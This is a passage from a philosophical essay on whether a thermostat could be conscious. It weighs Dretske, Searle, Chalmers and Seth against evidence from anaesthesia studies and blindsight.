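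But the comparison also suggests why Dretske's view is so hard to accept. The burn from the sun and the burn from the lamp would hurt equally, even though their different histories give them different names. Sunburn is therefore not the example Dretske needs, in which history would determine the feeling itself without leaving any trace in the body.

Chalmers notes that a related argument, in which surgeons replace the brain a little at a time, can also be used to vary the brain's history. Suppose they replace a man's neurons one by one with matching neurons that formed by chance in a swamp, and he reports seeing a bright red apple throughout. It would be strange if his experience faded gradually without his noticing, and just as strange if it vanished when the last neuron was replaced. Dretske could reply that the experience doesn't fade, because each new neuron takes over the function of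 the old one, as a replacement valve does in a heart. But then the man could end up physically identical to a newly formed Swampman, and he would see a red apple while Swampman saw nothing. Dretske's theory allows this, but it is hard to believe when nobody could find the difference by examining either of them.

### Assigning a meaning and assigning a feeling

A manufacturer can decide that a blue light on a thermostat means the furnace is running. The manual could also say that the thermostat feels cold when the light is blue, but printing this would not make it true. People can give a state a meaning by agreeing on one, which Searle calls derived intentionality, but they can't give it a feeling such as pain that way.

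The fact that all of a thermostat's meanings come from people doesn't show that it feels nothing. A tattoo also gets its meaning from people, and the skin under it can still hurt. A maker's sincere wish to build a thermostat that feels the cold isn't evidence that it does, either. A maker might build something that has feelings, but only by giving it whatever feelings require.

Dretske agrees that nobody can create an experience by decree, because he thinks decrees create only conventional functions. But he also thinks that an experience is just a representation with the right kind of function, and that its quality is the property it represents. Dogfish can sense electric fields, and according to Dretske, someone who knew exactly what a certain electric field is would know everything about the quality of a dogfish's experience of it. By the same reasoning, if a thermostat's states had natural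 functions and met his other conditions, anyone who understood temperature could know the quality of its experiences. Chalmers, by contrast, thinks we probably couldn't even imagine a thermostat's experiences.

It is hard to believe that physics could teach anyone what an electric field feels like to a dogfish. If it couldn't, then knowing what an experience represents doesn't fully tell us what it is like. Dretske may then be right about how states get their meaning, from evolution or from a factory, without having shown that their history affects what those states feel like. He conceded that he had only moved the puzzle about consciousness, from how brain tissue produces the look of an orange pumpkin to how it represents one.

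Design sometimes affects what counts as evidence of experience. A doll cries "ouch" when someone drops it because its makers put a recording in it, so the cry is no sign of pain. Nor would a shivering face on a thermostat's screen at 19°C be a sign that it felt cold. But discounting the face only leaves us with the same evidence we have about an ordinary thermostat. A thing's origin can also be a useful clue to what is inside it when we can't look. We can look inside a household thermostat, so finding out who made it adds nothing to what we know about how it works now.

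### Two thermostats and two people

We can isolate the effect of being designed by imagining that lightning strikes a scrapyard and produces an exact duplicate of a factory-made thermostat, down to the numbers on the dial. This table compares the two thermostats with an ordinary person and a newly formed Swampman.

| Does it have experience? | Dretske | Searle | Chalmers | Integrated information theory |
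|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory thermostat | No | No | Yes, if the unrestricted principle is true | Depends on the feedback inside it |
| Chance thermostat | No | No | Same as the factory one | Same as the factory one |
| Person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Swampman | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The 20 on the factory thermostat's dial stands for 20°C, but the same mark on the chance thermostat stands for nothing until somebody installs the device and starts using it. In both thermostats, a closed heating contact guarantees that the strip is below 20°C. Searle would say that neither thermostat believes anything, but that Swampman has real thoughts from the start because his brain has the same causal powers as Davidson's.

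On all four positions, the two thermostats are alike with regard to experience. Even on Dretske's theory, removing the designer doesn't make experience possible, because the chance thermostat has no functions at all. In his view, both thermostats lack experience because they have no history of natural selection and learning. The other three positions depend only on what a device is like now, which is the same for both.

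Only Dretske treats the person and Swampman differently, so only his theory makes history decisive. The theory is least convincing here, because Swampman has everything that doctors or scientists could ever find in a person in pain. Being designed is not enough to distinguish thermostats from people, since Dennett argues that natural selection designed people too. Dretske's distinction depends instead on selection having had no purposes of its own.

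Unless experience depends on history in the way Dretske thought, the fact that people designed the thermostat doesn't rule out its having experiences, and it isn't evidence that it has any. If Dretske is right, the factory thermostat feels nothing. But anyone who argues this way must also accept that an exact copy of a human being would feel nothing on the day it was made, even if it was begging for a painkiller.

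## What a thermostat might lack

If a device's origin doesn't settle whether it has experiences, perhaps its present make-up does. Chalmers wrote that anyone who finds the idea of a conscious thermostat crazy should at least explain why. Presumably such a person thinks thermostats lack a property that experience obviously requires. That property might be one that a mouse has and a thermostat lacks, or one that a person has and a mouse lacks. Chalmers could see no such property, and it wasn't obvious to him that there had to be one.

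A thermostat lacks many things, such as blood, eyes and a childhood. To meet the challenge, one has to name something it lacks and give a reason, apart from a wish to exclude thermostats, to think that experience requires it. Integrated information and natural functions are two candidates, each with a theory behind it, and there are several others.

### The powers of a brain

Searle suggested that thermostats lack the causal powers of brains. He argued that anything conscious must at least match the minimum powers by which brains cause consciousness, a standard he had illustrated with the replacement engine. He called this a trivial logical consequence of what we know about brains. He then asked what he should look for if he took his thermostat apart, and he could think of nothing.

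In his exchange of letters with Searle, Chalmers agreed that it is trivial to say a conscious system needs the powers to produce consciousness, and he objected to the point for that reason. Nobody can check whether a thermostat has those powers without first finding out whether it is conscious. Searle claimed that thermostats lack the necessary structure, but that was what the two disagreed about. Chalmers wrote that the mind-body problem would be half solved if anyone knew which structure was necessary.

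The engine comparison makes Searle's argument look more informative than it is. A mechanic can measure an engine's power on a test bench and predict how fast the car will go, but nobody can measure a brain's power to cause consciousness separately from the consciousness. An engine with a tenth of the power would still move the car, but more slowly, which suggests that a thermostat might have a very small amount of consciousness. To avoid this conclusion, Searle needs a threshold of power below which there is no consciousness, and he says there is one. Engines have a threshold too, because a very weak one can't overcome friction. But engineers know what friction is and how much of it a car has, and nobody knows what the equivalent would be for consciousness.

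Searle did explain how his argument could become more informative. He said researchers should work out how the brain produces consciousness, at first in terms of synapses, ion channels, 40-hertz oscillations and maps of neurons. Later they might discover general principles that also apply to other materials. A household thermostat has none of the things Searle listed. If the cause of consciousness is anything that neuroscientists currently suspect, the thermostat lacks it. This is a better reason for doubt than the engine. It would fail only if the general principles were broad enough for a strip and a contact to satisfy them, as Chalmers's unrestricted principle implies.

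Chalmers also remarked that nobody would have expected a "hunk of gray matter" to produce vivid experiences. Searle replied that plausibility is irrelevant to brute facts of biology, since we know that brains do produce them. That seems right, but it also means that the implausibility of a conscious thermostat can't count for much. Searle's remaining argument is that we have better evidence for experiences in brains than in thermostats.

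### Staying alive

A thermostat also isn't alive. The philosopher Hans Jonas wrote that an organism "has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence". A thermostat can spend ten years in a drawer and work again when someone reconnects it, whereas a mouse can't stop and start again.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth takes Jonas's remark as a motto for part of his argument. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) defends the view that only living things are conscious. He calls this biological naturalism, a name Searle had used for a slightly different view about brains. Seth doesn't claim that everything alive is conscious. That view is called biopsychism, and Seth refers to the philosopher Evan Thompson's work on it. Biopsychism alone wouldn't exclude the thermostat, because it makes life sufficient for consciousness but not necessary.

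Seth describes living things as autopoietic, or self-producing. A cell constantly rebuilds its own parts and maintains the boundary between itself and its surroundings. A car factory, by contrast, produces cars but not itself. Similarly, a thermostat maintains the temperature of a room but can't repair its own contacts if they corrode.

Seth connects life with experience through predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts the signals it will receive and corrects the predictions when they are wrong. Predictions about the outside world mostly help an animal find out what is there, while predictions about the inside of the body have more to do with control. They can work as set points, so that the body acts to bring its condition into line with the predicted one. Seth thinks this difference helps explain why emotions feel good or bad, while visual experiences present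 objects in space. He suggests that a shapeless feeling of simply being alive may even underlie all other experiences.

A thermostat has a set point too, and it acts to bring the room to that temperature. But it seems to lack any stake in the result. A body dies if it gets too cold, while a thermostat isn't harmed by a cold room. However, engineers also put thermostats on spacecraft, to turn on heaters before the electronics get cold enough to fail. Such a thermostat helps to preserve itself along with the rest of the craft, but it is hard to believe that this gives it feelings that a hallway thermostat lacks.

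Seth could answer that the spacecraft's thermostat still doesn't rebuild itself, whereas living things maintain themselves at every level. He cites a suggestion that neurons sometimes fire partly to prevent damaging chemicals from building up, in which case even a brain's signals are partly upkeep. He also describes the biochemist Nick Lane's proposal that the voltage a bacterium maintains across its membrane provides a physical basis for feeling, because it reflects how the bacterium is doing. A thermostat's open contact also has a voltage across it, but that voltage can't reflect how the thermostat is doing, because nothing goes well or badly for a thermostat.

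All this makes life a serious candidate, and a thermostat is definitely not alive, but it is hard to show that experience requires life. If Seth is right about emotions, being alive explains why human experience includes hunger and fear. Something with no body to keep alive might have neither and still have the simple "flash" of experience that Chalmers imagines. Seth distinguishes the claim that we can understand consciousness only in light of our nature as living things from the claim that consciousness depends on living material. He says the first is easier to defend, but only the second would rule out a conscious thermostat.

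Chalmers answered the objection about life only briefly. He wrote that a disembodied silicon brain arguably wouldn't be alive but might be conscious, as his arguments about replacing neurons with chips were meant to show. Seth doubts that silicon could do everything neurons do, because he sees no clear line between a neuron's signals and the chemistry that keeps it alive. If he is right, nobody could carry out the replacement Chalmers imagines, and the thought experiment tells us less about whether life matters to consciousness. But this doubt alone doesn't show that life matters.

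Several commentators who sympathise with Seth are unsure about his reasons. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes a more biological view of consciousness but thinks that relying on predictive processing is probably a mistake. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. If experience requires one of these properties, we should ask whether a thermostat has it, not whether a thermostat is alive. Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, says it isn't always clear which property of animals biological naturalists in general, including Searle, have in mind or why it matters. *Diverse Intelligence*, also a commentary, points to unexpected abilities in very minimal systems and expresses doubt that anyone can set convincing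 limits on what consciousness could be made of. That seems too quick, since an ability is not in itself a sign of experience, but it shows how little agreement there is about those limits.

### Wider access, learning and self-monitoring

Other candidates concern what a system does with its information. According to global workspace theory, consciousness depends on the brain sharing information widely among its parts. If you consciously see a red light, you can stop walking, mention the light to a friend or remember it the next day. A signal that only adjusts the size of your pupils doesn't have this range of effects.

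A thermostat does not clearly fail this test. Everything it does depends on the position of its strip, so that information reaches the whole system, though only because the system is so simple. Chalmers links human experience to information that is directly available for controlling behaviour as a whole, and the strip meets that standard. A defender of the theory could exclude the thermostat by requiring that many separate processes use the same information, but would then have to say how many are needed and why one or two are too few.

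The evidence is also limited by its reliance on reports. Researchers who study conscious perception usually compare what people report seeing with what they don't. People can report only information that has reached the parts of the brain that produce speech or some other deliberate response. So we would find a link between reported experience and wide availability even if there were also experiences that nobody could report. The experiments are good evidence about which information a person experiences, but much weaker evidence that experience requires wide availability.

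A thermostat more clearly lacks open-ended learning. The biologists Eva Jablonka and Simona Ginsburg argue that this kind of learning drove the evolution of consciousness, and in *Living and experiencing* they call it unlimited associative learning. An animal that has it can learn about new combinations of sights, sounds and actions, and build on what it has already learned. A thermostat's magnet preserves a trace of which threshold the room crossed last, but the strip responds the same way in its tenth winter as in its first. Some electronic thermostats learn what time people get up, but they adjust only a few quantities that their designers chose, and they could not learn on their own that a barking dog means the back door is open.

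Jablonka and Ginsburg's theory explains how consciousness may have evolved in animals, and a biologist might use open-ended learning as a sign that an animal is conscious. It doesn't follow that everything conscious can learn in this way. A man with severe amnesia may learn almost nothing new, but he still feels pain when he burns his hand. This is consistent with their account of how consciousness evolved, because his ancestors could learn and so could he once. But his case suggests that the pain of a burn doesn't depend on what the person can learn at the time. If consciousness could also arise without evolution, we couldn't use their theory to determine whether it had arisen in a thermostat.

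People also have some awareness of their own states. In higher-order theories, a state is conscious only if another state represents it in the right way. In the related attention schema theory, consciousness arises from a model of the control of attention. Such theories are attractive because it sounds odd to say that someone is consciously in pain but in no way aware of it. A plain thermostat seems to have no awareness or model of its own states, and McCarthy, who ascribed beliefs to thermostats, didn't ascribe to them any beliefs about their beliefs.

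But an electrician could easily give a thermostat a second switch that closes whenever the heating contact does, so that one state of the device indicates another. If that were enough, adding a switch could make an unconscious thermostat conscious. Higher-order theorists would presumably say that the second switch doesn't represent the contact's state as one of the thermostat's own mental states. The stricter their requirement, though, the more likely it is to exclude mice too. Chalmers thinks that people who doubt whether mice are conscious often confuse experience with self-consciousness. The theorists could reply that a mouse's brain represents its own states in a way much simpler than thinking about them. They would then have to explain what that way is and why the second switch doesn't count.

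### Shivering under anaesthetic

The human body has its own temperature control system, which keeps working when the person is unconscious. This allows a more direct test of whether registering a temperature and acting on it is enough for experience.

According to OpenAnesthesia's *Normal thermoregulation*, an unanaesthetised person's body takes no action within a range of core temperatures that is usually only 0.2 to 0.4°C wide. People sweat above that range, and below it the blood vessels near their skin narrow, which keeps heat in the core. Shivering starts if core temperature falls about another degree. So the body has separate thresholds for heating and cooling with a gap between them, like a thermostat with two contacts.

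Matsukawa and colleagues (1995), in *Propofol Linearly Reduces the Vasoconstriction and Shivering Thresholds*, measured how the anaesthetic propofol affects these thresholds in five healthy men, each studied on four days. On one day the men received no drug. On the other three, a computer-controlled pump gave them propofol at target concentrations of 2, 4 or 8 micrograms per millilitre of blood. Each day, the researchers warmed the men with a water mattress and hot air until they sweated, then cooled them slowly until blood flow in a fingertip almost stopped. They continued cooling until oxygen consumption rose by a quarter, which they counted as shivering. They adjusted the results for differences in skin temperature.

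For each extra microgram per millilitre, the core temperature at which the vessels narrowed fell by about 0.6°C, and the temperature at which shivering began fell by about 0.7°C. The sweating threshold barely changed. The table shows what these average slopes imply for each dose.

| Target dose (micrograms per ml) | Typical condition | Fall in threshold for narrowing of vessels | Fall in threshold for shivering | Range with no response |
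|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Awake | None | None | 0.2°C |
| 2 | Mildly sedated | 1.2°C | 1.4°C | 1.6°C |
| 4 | Deeply sedated | 2.4°C | 2.8°C | 3.0°C |
| 8 | Fully anaesthetised | 4.8°C | 5.6°C | 5.8°C |

Sessler (2008) reports in *Temperature monitoring and perioperative thermoregulation* that other general anaesthetics also lower the body's thresholds for responding to cold. During surgery, blood vessels usually narrow once a patient's temperature drops below 34.5°C, according to *Effect of Prewarming on Perioperative Hypothermia*.

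Anaesthesia therefore makes the body's thermostat much less sensitive but doesn't switch it off. Even at the highest dose, the men sweated when they were hot, and when they were cold enough, their blood vessels narrowed and they shivered. (Because of a pump error, one man had only about half the intended concentration when he shivered.) If they felt nothing, a person's body can detect cold and respond to it without the person feeling it.

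The weak point is the assumption that patients under anaesthetic have no experiences. Matsukawa and colleagues were studying temperature, not consciousness. Some patients remember dreams after an anaesthetic, and others might have experiences that they forget. Cases in which people are awake and can answer questions would help.

Epidural and spinal anaesthesia, which numb the lower body while the patient stays awake, come close. OpenAnesthesia's *Intraoperative hypothermia* notes that these patients typically don't complain of feeling cold even when their core temperature is dangerously low. How warm people feel depends mostly on their skin temperature, which the anaesthetic raises. The body can still shiver, but only at a lower core temperature than usual and about half as strongly. So a patient's body can respond to a cold core while she feels comfortable. But she still feels the warmth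 of her skin, so this case shows only that the feeling and the response can depend on different things.

Blindsight separates the two more strikingly. It occurs in some people with damage to the visual cortex, the part of the brain that first receives most signals from the eyes. The psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues described the best-known case in 1974. Surgeons had removed part of the right visual cortex of a man known as D.B., which left him blind in much of the left half of his visual field. The researchers showed him things in the blind area and asked him to guess where a spot of light was by reaching towards it, whether a line was vertical or horizontal, and whether a letter was an X or an O. As long as the lines and letters were large enough, he did far better than chance, yet he usually said that he had seen nothing. He was surprised to learn how well he had done,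 because he thought he had only been guessing.

D.B.'s brain distinguished more things than any household thermostat does, and the distinctions guided his hand and his answers. By his own account, he experienced none of them. Some researchers doubt such reports. The philosopher Ian Phillips has argued that people with blindsight have very poor conscious vision and are cautious about claiming to see. That could be true of some patients and is hard to rule out for any. But the evidence for unconscious processing isn't limited to blindsight, because brains also control breathing, digestion and the size of the pupils, mostly without people noticing.

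The evidence makes it hard to infer that a thermostat probably feels something just from its registering cold and turning on the furnace. In people, as far as anyone can tell, registering and controlling can happen without any experience of it. The evidence also weakens Chalmers's natural guess that each distinction a mouse's visual system makes and uses comes with a difference in the mouse's experience, because D.B.'s visual system made and used distinctions that he couldn't see.

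### Somebody else's experience

Chalmers suggests that the brain processes we call unconscious come with experiences that belong to some other subject, which lets him keep the unrestricted principle. The person would correspond to only one of the brain's many information-processing systems, perhaps the one that makes information available for control and report. He adds that if a tiny conscious being took over the work of one of his neurons, he wouldn't expect his own experience to change radically.

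On this view, the part of an anaesthetised man's brain that controls his temperature might have some simple experience while the man has none. D.B. might have been right that he saw nothing, even if part of his brain was seeing an X.

The reply is consistent, but it makes the principle very hard to test. Let U be the unrestricted principle together with this reply, and let R be the rival view that information comes with experience only when it is available to the whole person. Let E be the fact that D.B. guessed well and said that he saw nothing. Evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses according to how strongly each of them predicts it:

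$$\frac{P(U \mid E)}{P(R \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid U)}{P(E \mid R)} \times \frac{P(U)}{P(R)}.$$

Both views predict that D.B. will deny seeing the X, because both imply that *he* has no experience of it. The first fraction on the right is therefore 1, and the odds don't change. The same is true of anything else a person could say or do. So blindsight and anaesthesia don't count against the unrestricted principle, but no human report could favour it over this rival.

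We treat claims about other people's experiences as testable, even though we can't observe those experiences directly, because other people have brains like ours and describe what they feel. The temperature centre of an anaesthetised brain can't describe anything, and we know of no similar system that has experiences. Chalmers could point out that scientists accept conclusions about the centre of the sun, which nobody can visit, because they follow from laws that have passed tests elsewhere. If a law connecting information and experience passed every test on people, we might similarly use it to draw conclusions about thermostats. However, U and R predict the same results for every test on people and differ only about the hidden subjects, so the tests couldn't show which of them to apply to a thermostat. We would have to choose between them on other grounds, such as simplicity.

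The claim that unconscious processing comes with no experience at all also goes beyond the evidence, because no report from D.B. could show that nothing else in his head was seeing the X. It does, however, posit fewer subjects of experience.

### Who has to prove what

Searle complained in his review that Chalmers was trying to "shift the burden of argument" by asking other people to explain why thermostats aren't conscious. In the later exchange, he said Chalmers had the burden of proof for such implausible views.

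Chalmers addressed his challenge only to people who find the idea of a conscious thermostat crazy. That is a strong claim and needs some support, as does the claim that thermostats have experiences. Someone who says only that she doesn't know, as Chalmers did about panpsychism, doesn't need to support either claim.

In the same exchange, Searle wrote that the only systems we know for a fact to be conscious are living things with certain sorts of nervous systems. Chalmers agreed on his website, but said this doesn't imply that simple systems are unconscious, only that we don't know for a fact that they are conscious. He thought this could be a reason to be agnostic about panpsychism but not to reject it. When Searle added that a thermostat has nothing like a brain's specific processes, Chalmers accepted the difference but said Searle was simply assuming that experience requires those processes.

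The facts Searle mentions establish that we do not know that a thermostat has experience. To conclude that we know it has none, he needs the further premise that nothing so unlike a brain could be conscious. That premise may well be true, but it doesn't follow from the fact that brains are conscious, especially since he allows that an artificial brain made of other materials could be conscious too.

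A lack of evidence for something is good evidence against it when that thing would leave traces. If someone searches a kitchen carefully and finds no droppings or gnawed packets, there are probably no mice. But on Chalmers's view, a thermostat's strip would bend and its contact would close in exactly the same way with or without experience, so we should expect to find no sign of experience in either case. It is also unsurprising that all the confirmed cases of consciousness have brains, since we confirm consciousness mainly through reports and complicated behaviour, and so far we have looked for these mostly in creatures with brains.

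Not knowing whether a thermostat has experiences doesn't make the two answers equally likely. Someone with no idea whether a forest has an odd or even number of trees can reasonably treat the chances as even, but the thermostat lacks several things that experience might require: life, open-ended learning, a nervous system, and any but the simplest sort of wide access or self-monitoring. If experience requires any one of these, the thermostat has no experiences, even if we can't yet tell which one is required. It could have experiences only if none of them were necessary and a strip and a contact were enough. No evidence favours that combination, and the people who shiver without feeling cold make it harder to argue that registering a temperature and acting on it is enough.

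Searle therefore had good reason to think a conscious thermostat unlikely. To rule it out, as he did, he would have to identify something the thermostat lacks and show that experience requires it.
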